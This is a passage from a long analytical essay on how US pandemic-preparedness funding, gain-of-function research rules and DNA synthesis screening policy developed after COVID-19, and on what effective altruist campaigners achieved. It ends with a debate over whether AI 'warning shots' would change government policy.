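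The campaigners had also chosen not to build a mass movement. Sam Bankman-Fried told Harris that few people had yet made pandemic preparedness part of their political identity, and he saw this as an advantage. Once an outbreak is out of control, he said, governments force people to choose between their health and their freedom, and any decision deeply offends someone. He thought it better to pay for rapid containment in advance, through a dull budget line that nobody wanted to fight over.

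He was right about what happens during a pandemic. By 2021 Americans were fighting over masks and vaccines, and a loud campaign could have drawn preparedness into the same dispute. But a budget item that attracts little attention survives only while there is money for everything. When Democrats had to cut their package from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, they began with items that nobody would miss. The quiet approach had guarded against opponents the funding did not really have, and it left the funding without supporters to defend it.

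The choice of bill made this worse. Democrats were using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority of the Senate pass spending measures, so they needed no Republican votes. It was their one chance to pass policies that Republicans opposed, such as free preschool. They didn't want pandemic preparedness to displace those policies, because they expected to be able to fund it with Republican help at another time. Yglesias compared the policies to dessert and pandemic prevention to vegetables. The campaigners had also kept preparedness carefully nonpartisan, which made it a bad fit for a bill that only one party was writing.

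The alternative was the ordinary yearly budget. Republicans could help there, but Congress usually starts from last year's figure and adds a little, so 30% growth is a very good result for a programme. The White House plan required some budgets to grow several times over.

A louder campaign might not have saved the money in 2021, since Manchin blocked the whole package, including its climate programmes. The Inflation Reduction Act, the Democrats' second chance, is a better test of whether campaigning mattered, because by then the climate movement had made its programmes too important to leave out and nobody had done the same for pandemic programmes. The White House also shares the blame, because it halved its own request before the hardest bargaining began.

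### The $88.2 billion request and the PREVENT Pandemics Act

In March 2022 Biden asked for more than ever. The White House wanted $88.2 billion over five years, divided as follows:

- $40 billion for the health department's emergency agency, to develop and manufacture vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment
- $28 billion for the CDC, mainly for public health systems and early warning
- $12.1 billion for research at the National Institutes of Health
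- $6.5 billion for work abroad, including $500 million for CEPI
- $1.6 billion for the Food and Drug Administration

Of this, $1.8 billion would go to making laboratories safer and preventing the misuse of biology. The request also covered tools to "suppress pathogen transmission in the built environment", wording close to that of one of the commission's 15 priorities. The campaigners' ideas had become part of official thinking, whether through the commission or through people who had worked with it.

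The money was to be mandatory, meaning that Congress would commit it for all five years instead of deciding on it every year. This was a sensible way to protect preparedness from the cycle of panic and neglect, but it needed approval from lawmakers who were already losing interest, and Congress provided none of the money. *FY 2025 President's Request*, from ASPR, the health department's emergency agency, shows no mandatory pandemic money for the agency in 2023 or 2024. It includes the agency's share of a new $20 billion request for the health agencies, which Congress also did not grant.

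Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, proposed the PREVENT Pandemics Act. The Institute for Progress thought their March 2022 draft was unlikely to prevent a pandemic because it provided too little money. For example, it required officials to report every year on vaccine progress but did not fund the work. The think tank had more hope for a new White House office that could press for funding later. It also warned against waiting, because public support was probably at its peak while people still remembered COVID-19.

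The Institute for Progress argued for more money with a calculation. If a pandemic costs the country $16 trillion and happens once a century, preventing it is worth up to $160 billion a year. That upper limit assumes the spending would prevent the pandemic completely, but even if $10 billion a year reduced the damage by only a tenth, the benefit would be $16 billion a year.

Congress passed a version of the act in its yearly spending law in December 2022. The act created the White House office, which emptied, like other federal preparedness offices, after Trump returned to power. It also changed how agencies organise their work, but it authorised far less money than the White House had wanted. Authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money separately. The money the campaigners did win came through ordinary budgets, as modest increases for existing agencies.

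### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

Some effective altruists concluded that pandemic prevention needed an advocate in Congress. Carrick Flynn, a lawyer, entered the Democratic primary for a new U.S. House seat in Oregon that Democrats expected to win. He had grown up poor in the state, studied at Yale and helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. In a candidate survey reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*, he wrote that he had worked on pandemic preparedness for years before COVID-19, but he listed green jobs as his first priority and pandemics as his second.

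Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a close friend of Flynn's who ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants, endorsed him in a personal capacity and gave the legal maximum of $5,800. Snyder-Beattie argued that nobody in Congress was fighting for the $65 billion White House plan as hard as it deserved. He reasoned that if electing Flynn added even a 1-in-500 chance of eventually passing something like it, the expected gain would be $130 million in preparedness spending. This is a typical effective altruist argument, and its result depends on the 1-in-500 figure, which was a guess.

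Sam Bankman-Fried's political committee, Protect Our Future, soon made the race famous. By April 2022 Flynn had attracted more than twice as much outside spending as any other congressional candidate, according to OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022). The House Majority PAC, linked to then-Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also backed Flynn, although national party groups rarely take sides in an open primary. Willamette Week's *Outside Spending Dominates in Oregon's Congressional Swing Districts* (2022) attributes the PAC's support to Bankman-Fried's hint that he might spend up to $1 billion on elections before 2024.

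Flynn lost badly on 17 May, finishing second of nine candidates with 13,052 votes (18.4%). Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with 26,101 (36.8%).

Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put the cost of each of his votes at $1,217, but it used an early and incomplete count. The final result and the spending totals in ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race* and ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon* give a lower figure:

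| Spending on Flynn's side | Amount |
|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | $11,388,396 |
| House Majority PAC | $939,477 |
| Flynn's own campaign | $1,147,786 |
| **Total** | **$13,475,659** |
| **Per vote (13,052 votes)** | **$1,032** |

Based on the early count, Salinas and her backers had spent about $101 per vote. Two other candidates, who had cryptocurrency fortunes of their own, spent $367 and $198 per vote. Protect Our Future spent $10.5 million of its money supporting Flynn, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*. It spent nearly all of the rest attacking Salinas in the final days.

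Local critics thought the campaign had neglected Oregon. Flynn never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he annoyed environmentalists by criticising efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. A Democratic organiser in the district said voters saw his advertisements constantly but could not work out what he had done or wanted to do. She counted fewer than ten Oregon donors to Flynn outside his family, while Salinas had more than 750 contributions from the state. She also found the attacks on Salinas dishonest and thought the movement would have done more for pandemic preparedness by spending the money on winning Salinas over.

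Many supporters thought the campaign had been a reasonable bet despite the loss. One estimated that Flynn had started with a 30% chance in the primary and an 80% chance in the general election, so $13 million bought a 24% chance of a seat, or about $54 million per seat. Another supporter thought 30% was too high for a newcomer running against a state legislator with the local party behind her. Supporters also took comfort from Flynn's second-place finish. They advised future candidates to hold local office first, build ties in the district and vote regularly, since Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections.

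They also noticed that opponents had attacked cryptocurrency and outside money but not effective altruism, though they could have targeted Flynn for being a vegan who had written about superintelligent AI with Nick Bostrom. His rivals may have focused on the money because a billionaire's millions are easier to explain in a television advertisement than a philosophy of giving.

The result is weak evidence of how much voters cared about pandemics, since the race centered on money, local ties and, after a leaked Supreme Court draft, abortion. But if preventing pandemics had been a popular cause in 2022, a candidate with the most expensive advertising in the country should have won more than a fifth of the Democratic vote. The campaigners failed to find a base of support in Congress in 2021 or in Oregon a year later. Salinas won the seat in November.

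### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried was already losing interest in politics. By October 2022 he was largely absent from the general election, and other Democratic groups had to pay for advertising in places where they had expected his help. He lost his fortune the next month. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that his trading firm, Alameda Research, depended heavily on a digital token that FTX had created. FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money, but Alameda had used billions of dollars of their deposits. FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

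A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had paid for political donations with his customers' money. Politicians who had taken such donations hurried to return them or give them to charity.

The damage to pandemic preparedness was serious. Guarding Against Pandemics lost its funder, and the best-known advocate of the cause was now a criminal defendant. Founders Pledge later found that the field had also lost millions in promised grants. Sceptics could suspect that the pandemic work had been a way for a cryptocurrency executive to win political allies in Washington while Congress was deciding how to regulate the industry.

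But FTX's collapse cannot explain the campaign's failure. By then the House package had been dead for eleven months, the Inflation Reduction Act had left out pandemics, and Congress had ignored the $88.2 billion request since March. The PREVENT Pandemics Act became law seven weeks after the bankruptcy, so lawmakers do not seem to have treated the subject as tainted. The collapse mostly reduced the chance of a second attempt, because the lobby had depended almost wholly on one man, who was now disgraced.

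### Federal spending in 2019 and 2026

No single series covers all federal biodefence spending before and after the pandemic. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) gives a total of $12.06 billion for 2022 across 16 departments and agencies. This total excludes the special COVID-19 funds of 2020 and 2021 but includes some spending on services during the Omicron wave. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) gives $14.24 billion for 2018, but this includes protection against nuclear and chemical disasters. Comparing the two totals would wrongly suggest that spending fell.

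The emergency agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), offers a better comparison because it runs many of the same programmes as before the pandemic. These figures come from ASPR's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund Operating Plan for 2019* and the agency's plan for this year (ASPR (2026)):

| Programme | 2019, in millions of dollars | 2026, in millions of dollars | Change |
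|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 562 | 1,050 | +87% |
| Project BioShield, which buys new treatments for threats such as anthrax | 735 | 850 | +16% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 604 | 1,000 | +66% |
| All of ASPR except pandemic influenza | 2,299 | 3,385 | +47% |

Consumer prices rose by more than a quarter over the same years, so the agency's real growth was perhaps 15%. After inflation, funding for BARDA and the stockpile still grew considerably, while funding for BioShield and hospital preparedness fell. Hospital preparedness received $265 million in 2019. In 2026 its main grants total $240 million, and the wider budget line that contains them totals $307 million.

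The increase came in the first years after the outbreak. ASPR's budget had reached $3.63 billion by 2023 and is $3.69 billion now, which is less after inflation. The CDC's core funding also rose in 2022 and 2023, then stayed roughly flat, with slight cuts in 2024 and 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The pandemic therefore raised the normal level of spending, and the neglect that followed was more stagnation than collapse.

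COVID-19 is by far the most likely cause of the increase, but the campaigners' part in it is hard to detect. ASPR's yearly budget, excluding influenza, is about $1.1 billion higher than in 2019. That increase is roughly a tenth of what the commission wanted for the Apollo Program. The agency also has a programme for "Disease X", an unknown future pathogen. This is close to the kind of programme existential-risk researchers had asked for, but it receives only $10 million a year.

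Officials themselves think the country spends far too little. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July, covers spending on drugs, vaccines and other countermeasures at four health agencies. The agencies received $6.7 billion in 2025, and the government estimates that they need $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029. If funding stays at the level the president proposed for 2026, they will fall $33.5 billion short. That shortfall is a little more than the $30 billion Biden first asked for in 2021, although the estimate also covers chemical and nuclear threats and doesn't account for competing demands on the budget.

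The present administration wants to spend less. It proposed $750 million for the stockpile in 2026, and Congress provided $1 billion. Daniel Gerstein, a former homeland security official, warned in Leader's Edge (2025) that cuts to federal science and health agencies would weaken preparations for both natural outbreaks and attacks. Faust (2026) reported in October, in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, that the White House was again seeking deep cuts to the health department and that Congress was set to reject the plan, as it had the year before.

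## Rules on dangerous research and on DNA orders

While Congress was refusing most of the money for preparedness, the White House could still write rules. Existential-risk researchers and the expert centres close to them especially wanted tighter control of gain-of-function research and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. By late 2026 the United States had new policies on both, and different people had pushed for each.

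### The funding pause and the complaint about 2017

Biologists have argued since 2011 about experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Supporters say such work shows which wild strains to watch and helps with vaccines. Opponents fear an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is supposed to prevent.

In the summer of 2014 the CDC announced that about 75 of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a federal storeroom. That October the government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

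Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who later co-wrote the proposal for COVID-19 challenge trials, argued for a moratorium that year with Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre. They multiplied the chance that someone in a laboratory catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world:

| Basis | Chance of an infection per year | Chance that it spreads worldwide | Chance of a pandemic per year |
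|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 0.2% | 5% to 60% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| One full-time worker | 1% | 5% to 60% | 0.05% to 0.6% |

They offered this to illustrate what a full risk analysis would do. Open Philanthropy had not yet started its biosecurity programme, so its money had nothing to do with this early pressure.

The government ended the pause in December 2017 and had a panel in the health department review the riskiest proposals instead. The panel looked at only a few projects in the following years.

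After COVID-19, a critic within effective altruism complained that the movement's organisations had not been paying attention when the pause ended. The critic took the lowest rate per worker, assumed that 20 people did such research, and calculated a 1% chance of a pandemic each year. Lipsitch had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2017, so the movement could hardly claim it had not been told. Others replied that many effective altruists were worried about this research and were working on the problem. One also doubted that the experiments in Wuhan fell under the narrow definition Lipsitch had used. If they did not, keeping the pause might have made no difference even if the virus came from a laboratory.

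The critic was wrong to say that the movement ignored the issue. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to Inglesby's centre, and researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, including Andrew Snyder-Beattie, proposed that laboratories doing such work insure themselves against damage from an accident. But nobody in the movement seems to have campaigned to keep the pause, and the movement had no lobbying group that could have done so.

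### The policy of May 2024

Officials had reopened the dispute before the pandemic gave it new urgency. The government's advisory board on biosecurity took up the 2017 rules in January 2020, before COVID-19 had reached most countries, and returned to them in 2022. Inglesby, Lipsitch and several colleagues published their own proposals for stronger oversight that year.

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that combined the rules on research that people could misuse with those on pathogens that scientists had made more capable of causing a pandemic. Universities had a year to prepare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. This was the closest that specialists with ties to Open Philanthropy came to getting what they wanted, because the policy extended review without banning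 whole kinds of research. It came more than four years after the outbreak. By then Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, had already used gain-of-function policy as a test of whether governments learn from disasters.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May Donald Trump signed an order to revise or replace it.

### Who wanted the 2025 order

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China. It also suspended such research in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Grant recipients who broke the rules could lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

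The order's stated reasons included COVID-19 but not AI. Trump accused the Biden administration of weak oversight and of paying for research in China, "even after COVID-19 revealed the risk of such practices". The order did not directly claim that the virus came from a laboratory, but less than three weeks earlier the White House had replaced the government's main COVID-19 website with a page arguing that it did. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* reported that Trump was using the theory to justify the order. The headline's "unsupported" is too strong, since the CIA had leaned towards a laboratory origin that January, though with low confidence.

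The pressure came mainly from Republicans and from scientists who had fallen out with the public health establishment during the pandemic. Senator Rand Paul had for years accused Anthony Fauci of funding dangerous work in Wuhan, which Fauci denied, and had proposed an independent board to review risky research. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor known for opposing lockdowns, now ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH). He said in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy that followed the order fulfilled a pledge from his confirmation hearing. The day after the announcement, a Republican-led Senate committee questioned Fauci about his handling of the pandemic. Fauci repeatedly declined to answer, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself (AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in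 a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026)).

Public evidence does not seem to settle whether officials consulted groups linked to effective altruism before the order, which names only government bodies. Private conversations are quite possible, but this administration did not need effective altruists to persuade it that laboratories were dangerous. The order also scrapped a policy close to what Inglesby and Lipsitch had asked for, which would be odd if their advice had shaped it.

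### Forty suspended projects and a ban

NIH began carrying out the order within two days. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translated news report on the Chinese site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis is a strange main target for a policy meant to prevent another COVID-19, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

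The new policy was due in September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and could seriously harm society. If a project only might have such a result, an independent body must review it first, normally within 90 days. That body resembles the board Paul had wanted. Privately funded research is still not banned, but universities that take federal money must report it.

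The loudest objections came from microbiologists. Their professional society, the ASM, warned that the ban would hinder the country's response to future outbreaks, and one of its officers argued for spending on safer facilities instead (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). People who had long wanted stricter rules were also unhappy. Lipsitch said in an article carried by 虎嗅网 that the policy was so uncertain in practice that it could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

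One clause in the policy looks like the work of the effective altruist network. It counts the creation of mirror organisms, the hypothetical microbes that Coefficient Giving is trying to prevent, as dangerous gain-of-function research. The 2025 order had not mentioned them. Scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature, and no government had yet passed a law against such work. The clause is the policy's best evidence of the network's influence, but the danger it addresses is unrelated to COVID-19.

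AI has a small place in the policy. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials from several agencies will instead monitor how AI and biology are developing together. The agencies that fund research have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply the new rules. The 2025 suspensions continue until the agencies have explained this and the review body exists.

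### Why companies check DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can order it online from a company that makes DNA to specification. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous pathogen might try the same thing. When screening an order, the company compares it with a list of worrying sequences and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the DNA.

The industry started screening DNA orders long before the pandemic. In 2009 leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The American government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026).

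Companies that voluntarily screen DNA orders pay for software and staff, and sometimes delay or refuse a sale, so a competitor that doesn't screen can be faster and cheaper. This gives the companies that screen a commercial reason to want a law that binds everyone, which is unusual for a safety rule and made the campaign for screening much easier.

### IBBIS and SecureDNA

NTI tried to make screening cheaper. In January 2020, NTI and the World Economic Forum called for a common screening system that any company could use and an international body to maintain standards. They had worked on the proposal during 2019, so COVID-19 cannot have inspired it. Jaime Yassif, who had moved to NTI from Open Philanthropy the year before, led much of the later work.

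The new body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), opened in Geneva in February 2024 as an independent organisation. Its first director was Piers Millett, who had co-written the Oxford estimates of extinction risk. IBBIS offers its screening software, the Common Mechanism, for free and publishes the code. Tessa Alexanian, who had interviewed biosecurity experts for 80,000 Hours, spent several years building it.

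SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, screens DNA orders for free. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the project with an international group of cryptographers. Their system can check an order without revealing its contents to the people who run it, which matters to companies with trade secrets. Esvelt also co-founded SecureBio, one of the larger recipients of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants.

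Governments could have paid for such tools but mostly left that to donors. In Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*, a former senior American official predicted that "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded". The tools helped answer the objection that a screening rule would burden small companies, but they could not make anyone screen orders.

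### From voluntary guidance to the AI order

The official reasons for screening changed several times:

| Date | Step | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Voluntary American guidance | Progress in making DNA |
| October 2023 | Joe Biden's executive order on AI calls for a screening framework | AI |
| April 2024 | Framework for buyers with federal research money | AI |
| October 2024 | Voluntary British guidance | Biological threats of all kinds |
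| May 2025 | Trump's order on biological research calls for a revised framework | Dangerous research, with COVID-19 as a warning |
| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan supports screening | AI |
| November 2026 | National policy with penalties | Carrying out the May 2025 order |

Screening of DNA orders in the United States stayed voluntary while COVID-19 dominated politics. That changed with Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023, which gave the White House 180 days to write a framework for screening. Researchers with federal grants would then have to buy DNA from companies that followed it. The order also required developers to report AI models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. It also told the government to study how AI might help people make biological weapons.

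The White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on time and gave managing AI risk as its purpose. Under the framework, companies would declare that they check orders and customers, keep records and report suspicious requests to the FBI. The EA Forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* also traced the framework to the AI order, not to the pandemic.

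Effective altruists had helped make the connection between AI and biology. In June 2023 Esvelt and colleagues described a class at MIT in which students without a scientific background used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. The next month Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic and an early supporter of effective altruism, warned the Senate that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. Later that year journalists reported that the RAND Corporation, which Jason Matheny ran and Open Philanthropy supported, had been closely involved in preparing Biden's order. They emphasised the order's reporting rules for AI models, so RAND's part in its clause on DNA is less certain.

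Britain's voluntary guidance of October 2024 had more to do with the pandemic, since it came out of the Biological Security Strategy.

### Screening under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The screening framework remained in place until the May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it. The new order called for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable", the same words as in the 2024 framework. Its drafters evidently worked from the Biden administration's text, so officials already in the field, or their advisers, probably had a say in this part. The section on gain-of-function research does not follow the earlier policy in this way.

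The 90 days passed without a replacement. In July 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, praised the order for requiring a proposal for legislation and urged the White House to involve Congress sooner (*Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025)). The group was advising on how to carry out an order that Trump had already signed, so its advice doesn't show that it had influenced the order.

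Support for compulsory screening grew during 2026, and much of it came from people who worried about AI. The Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening by every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening. Nobel laureates, national security specialists and executives of companies that make DNA also signed (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The chief executives of AI companies had no such interest in pandemic budgets in 2021. Because it feared AI-assisted attacks, the administration was by August reviving biosecurity work it had earlier cut, according to The Jerusalem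 Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to agreement between the parties on national security, support from industry and several biosecurity incidents. She does not credit the COVID-19 record of the Johns Hopkins centre, where she works, although the centre had good reason to mention it if it had been important.

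### The policy of November 2026

The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Researchers with federal life sciences grants will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The main change is that suppliers can no longer qualify just by vouching for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test their screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of those that qualify, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

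Specialists mostly welcomed the policy. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, 王 (2026) described it in the context of growing fear that AI would make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but worried that NIST had a lot to do quickly without assured funding. Esvelt was glad that the government had at least made a start. Gronvall considered screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spent on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against any pandemic.

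The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't bind anyone without federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argued that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and that a later president could rewrite the policy. NTI therefore wants Congress to combine a Senate bill with a House bill, *H.R. 10197* (PolicySoup, 2026), which dates from the end of August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

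The network that Open Philanthropy helped to build treated the policy as its own victory. On the day the policy came out, Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit with roots in effective altruist philanthropy, hired Alexanian to run its DNA programme. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) thanked "champions inside and outside of government" and described Alexanian as a key adviser on several major policies. This praise came from Alexanian's new employer, so it is not neutral evidence, but Alexanian had also built one of the free tools. Sentinel wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, though it admits that advances in AI may one day make screening less useful.

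### Suspicion of laboratories and fear of AI

COVID-19 was essential to the gain-of-function ban because it raised suspicion of virologists, not because it raised trust in the people who had warned about laboratories. Inglesby and Lipsitch had made a careful case since 2014 and got a moderate policy that never took effect. A different coalition, angry about the pandemic and mostly uninterested in existential risk, then won the much harsher ban. Effective altruists could count the ban as adoption of their policy only if they ignored the objections of the specialists they had trusted on the subject.

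DNA screening is stronger evidence of the movement's influence than the research rules are, but it does less to show that COVID-19 vindicated the movement. NTI and Esvelt started their projects before the pandemic, and the first American screening requirement followed from an order on AI. Few people in 2023 had thought seriously about both AI and biological weapons, but effective altruist donors had supported work on both for years. This gave the movement's experts an advantage they had lacked during the pandemic, though under Trump the DNA companies' support and the rivalry with China probably mattered as much.

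People in the movement now argue for biosecurity in much the same way. In October 2026, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and biosecurity, published a plan for the field called *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026). The plan puts pathogens engineered with the help of AI ahead of natural ones. Its brief history of pandemics mentions the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and HIV, but not COVID-19.

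## The dispute over what the pandemic implies for AI risk advocates

Many people who worry about AI have hoped for a warning shot, a smaller disaster that might move governments to act against the worst case. COVID-19 showed them how governments respond to such a disaster in a related field. In early 2021 Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small AI safety organisation in California, was urging effective altruists to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. By October 2022 he thought the practice had gone badly enough to draw a conclusion from it.

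### Soares's argument

The argument of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022) has five steps:

1. Pandemic policy is the easier problem. Governments often pay for the research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and hardly anyone but the researchers would miss it. AI companies expect enormous profits, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract.
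2. A disaster had just shown governments the danger. It killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.
3. Advocates made a "valiant effort" to use the opportunity.
4. They achieved "approximately nothing". No global ban on gain-of-function research was in sight, and governments had put no serious money into measures that might help.
5. Governments that fail at the easier problem straight after a disaster will fail at the harder one too, so a warning shot will not rescue AI policy.

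Soares did not rule out the view that AI can go well without governments. But he wrote that anyone who expected governments to take the danger seriously after a disaster had to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

### Other shocks and other bans

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that COVID-19 was a single example, and that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He thought there might still be a 10% chance of governments behaving sensibly about AI, and asked for research on cases where they had handled something harder than a pandemic.

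Other readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum suggested some examples. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a separate post, adds Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

| Shock or threat | What governments did | Why AI may be different |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | The United States tripled the budget of its National Science Foundation by 1959 | The money went into a race, not into restraint |
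| Nuclear weapons | Kept them to a small number of countries | Both superpowers wanted this and could put pressure on smaller states |
| Chemical weapons | Banned them and destroyed most stockpiles | They are of little use against a strong army |
| CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | Phased them out by treaty | Industry had good substitutes |
| The millennium bug | Repaired their computers in time | Everyone knew the fault and the deadline |

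One commenter recalled that Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the Oxford survey of catastrophic risks, once looked into such bans and found that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. By that rule, gain-of-function research should have been easy to stop, and AI will be very hard to stop.

Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample, because governments slowed their spread even though many countries had strong reasons to want them. If that was harder than banning gain-of-function research would have been, governments can fail at an easier task and still manage a harder one. A defender of Soares answered that failing at something easy is still evidence about harder things. His opponent agreed, but said it was much weaker evidence than Soares needed. That seems right. The pandemic should lower hopes for AI policy, but a single case can't show that such policy will fail.

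The precedents also show that governments may respond to a dangerous technology by rushing to develop it. Western governments built an atomic bomb after physicists persuaded them that one was possible, and Sputnik led to more rockets.

Some readers doubted that COVID-19 had been a warning about laboratories, because officials mostly believed the virus had a natural origin. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that governments were also neglecting vaccine development, which protects against natural viruses too. But the objection raises a real difficulty for AI. In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern argued that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that a company can easily fix. Another commenter expected people to blame the first AI accident on a bad chief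 executive.

### Effort, seniority and time

Soares did not list the campaigns he had in mind, and several readers asked what anyone had tried. His third step holds up on funding, since Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied hard for the $30 billion and spent heavily on it. It mostly fails on gain-of-function research, his main example, because nobody in the movement seems to have campaigned to keep the American funding pause. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* proposed such a campaign as a way to learn what works. Its author vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity people were not very interested because they saw easier ways to make progress.

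A British advocate had the opposite experience to Soares's. The advocate wrote a paper for the government on managing risks, found officials willing to change, and came to think that influencing policy was easy and that too few people were doing it. The advocate suggested that luck, a more receptive country or better methods might explain the difference, and also wondered how much effort the Americans had really made.

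British officials adopted several of the researchers' ideas, but these cost a few million pounds, while the Americans asked for tens of billions of dollars. Influencing the British government may have felt easy partly because the requests were cheap. Officials did not adopt the request that most resembled a policy for AI, a Chief Risk Officer to cover every extreme risk.

Soares had more sympathy for the argument that the movement's advisers were too junior. Effective altruists had worked on pandemic policy for only a few years, and in 20 years their experts would be much more senior. He doubted this would make enough difference, and the events of 2021 support him. Beth Cameron and Tom Inglesby were already in government, and Bill Gates had been meeting heads of government for years. Congress still cut the money because voters were not demanding it and leaders could drop it without opposition.

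Another reply was that Soares had judged too soon. A commenter who worked on reforming institutions wrote that campaigners outside the movement expect to need six to ten years, with many failures along the way, to win important legislation. The commenter cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, which helped to win Medicare the power to negotiate drug prices in the Inflation Reduction Act, the same law that left out pandemics. Writing shortly before Sam Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, the commenter also saw his emergence as a political donor as a sign of the movement's growing influence.

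### Bensinger's defence

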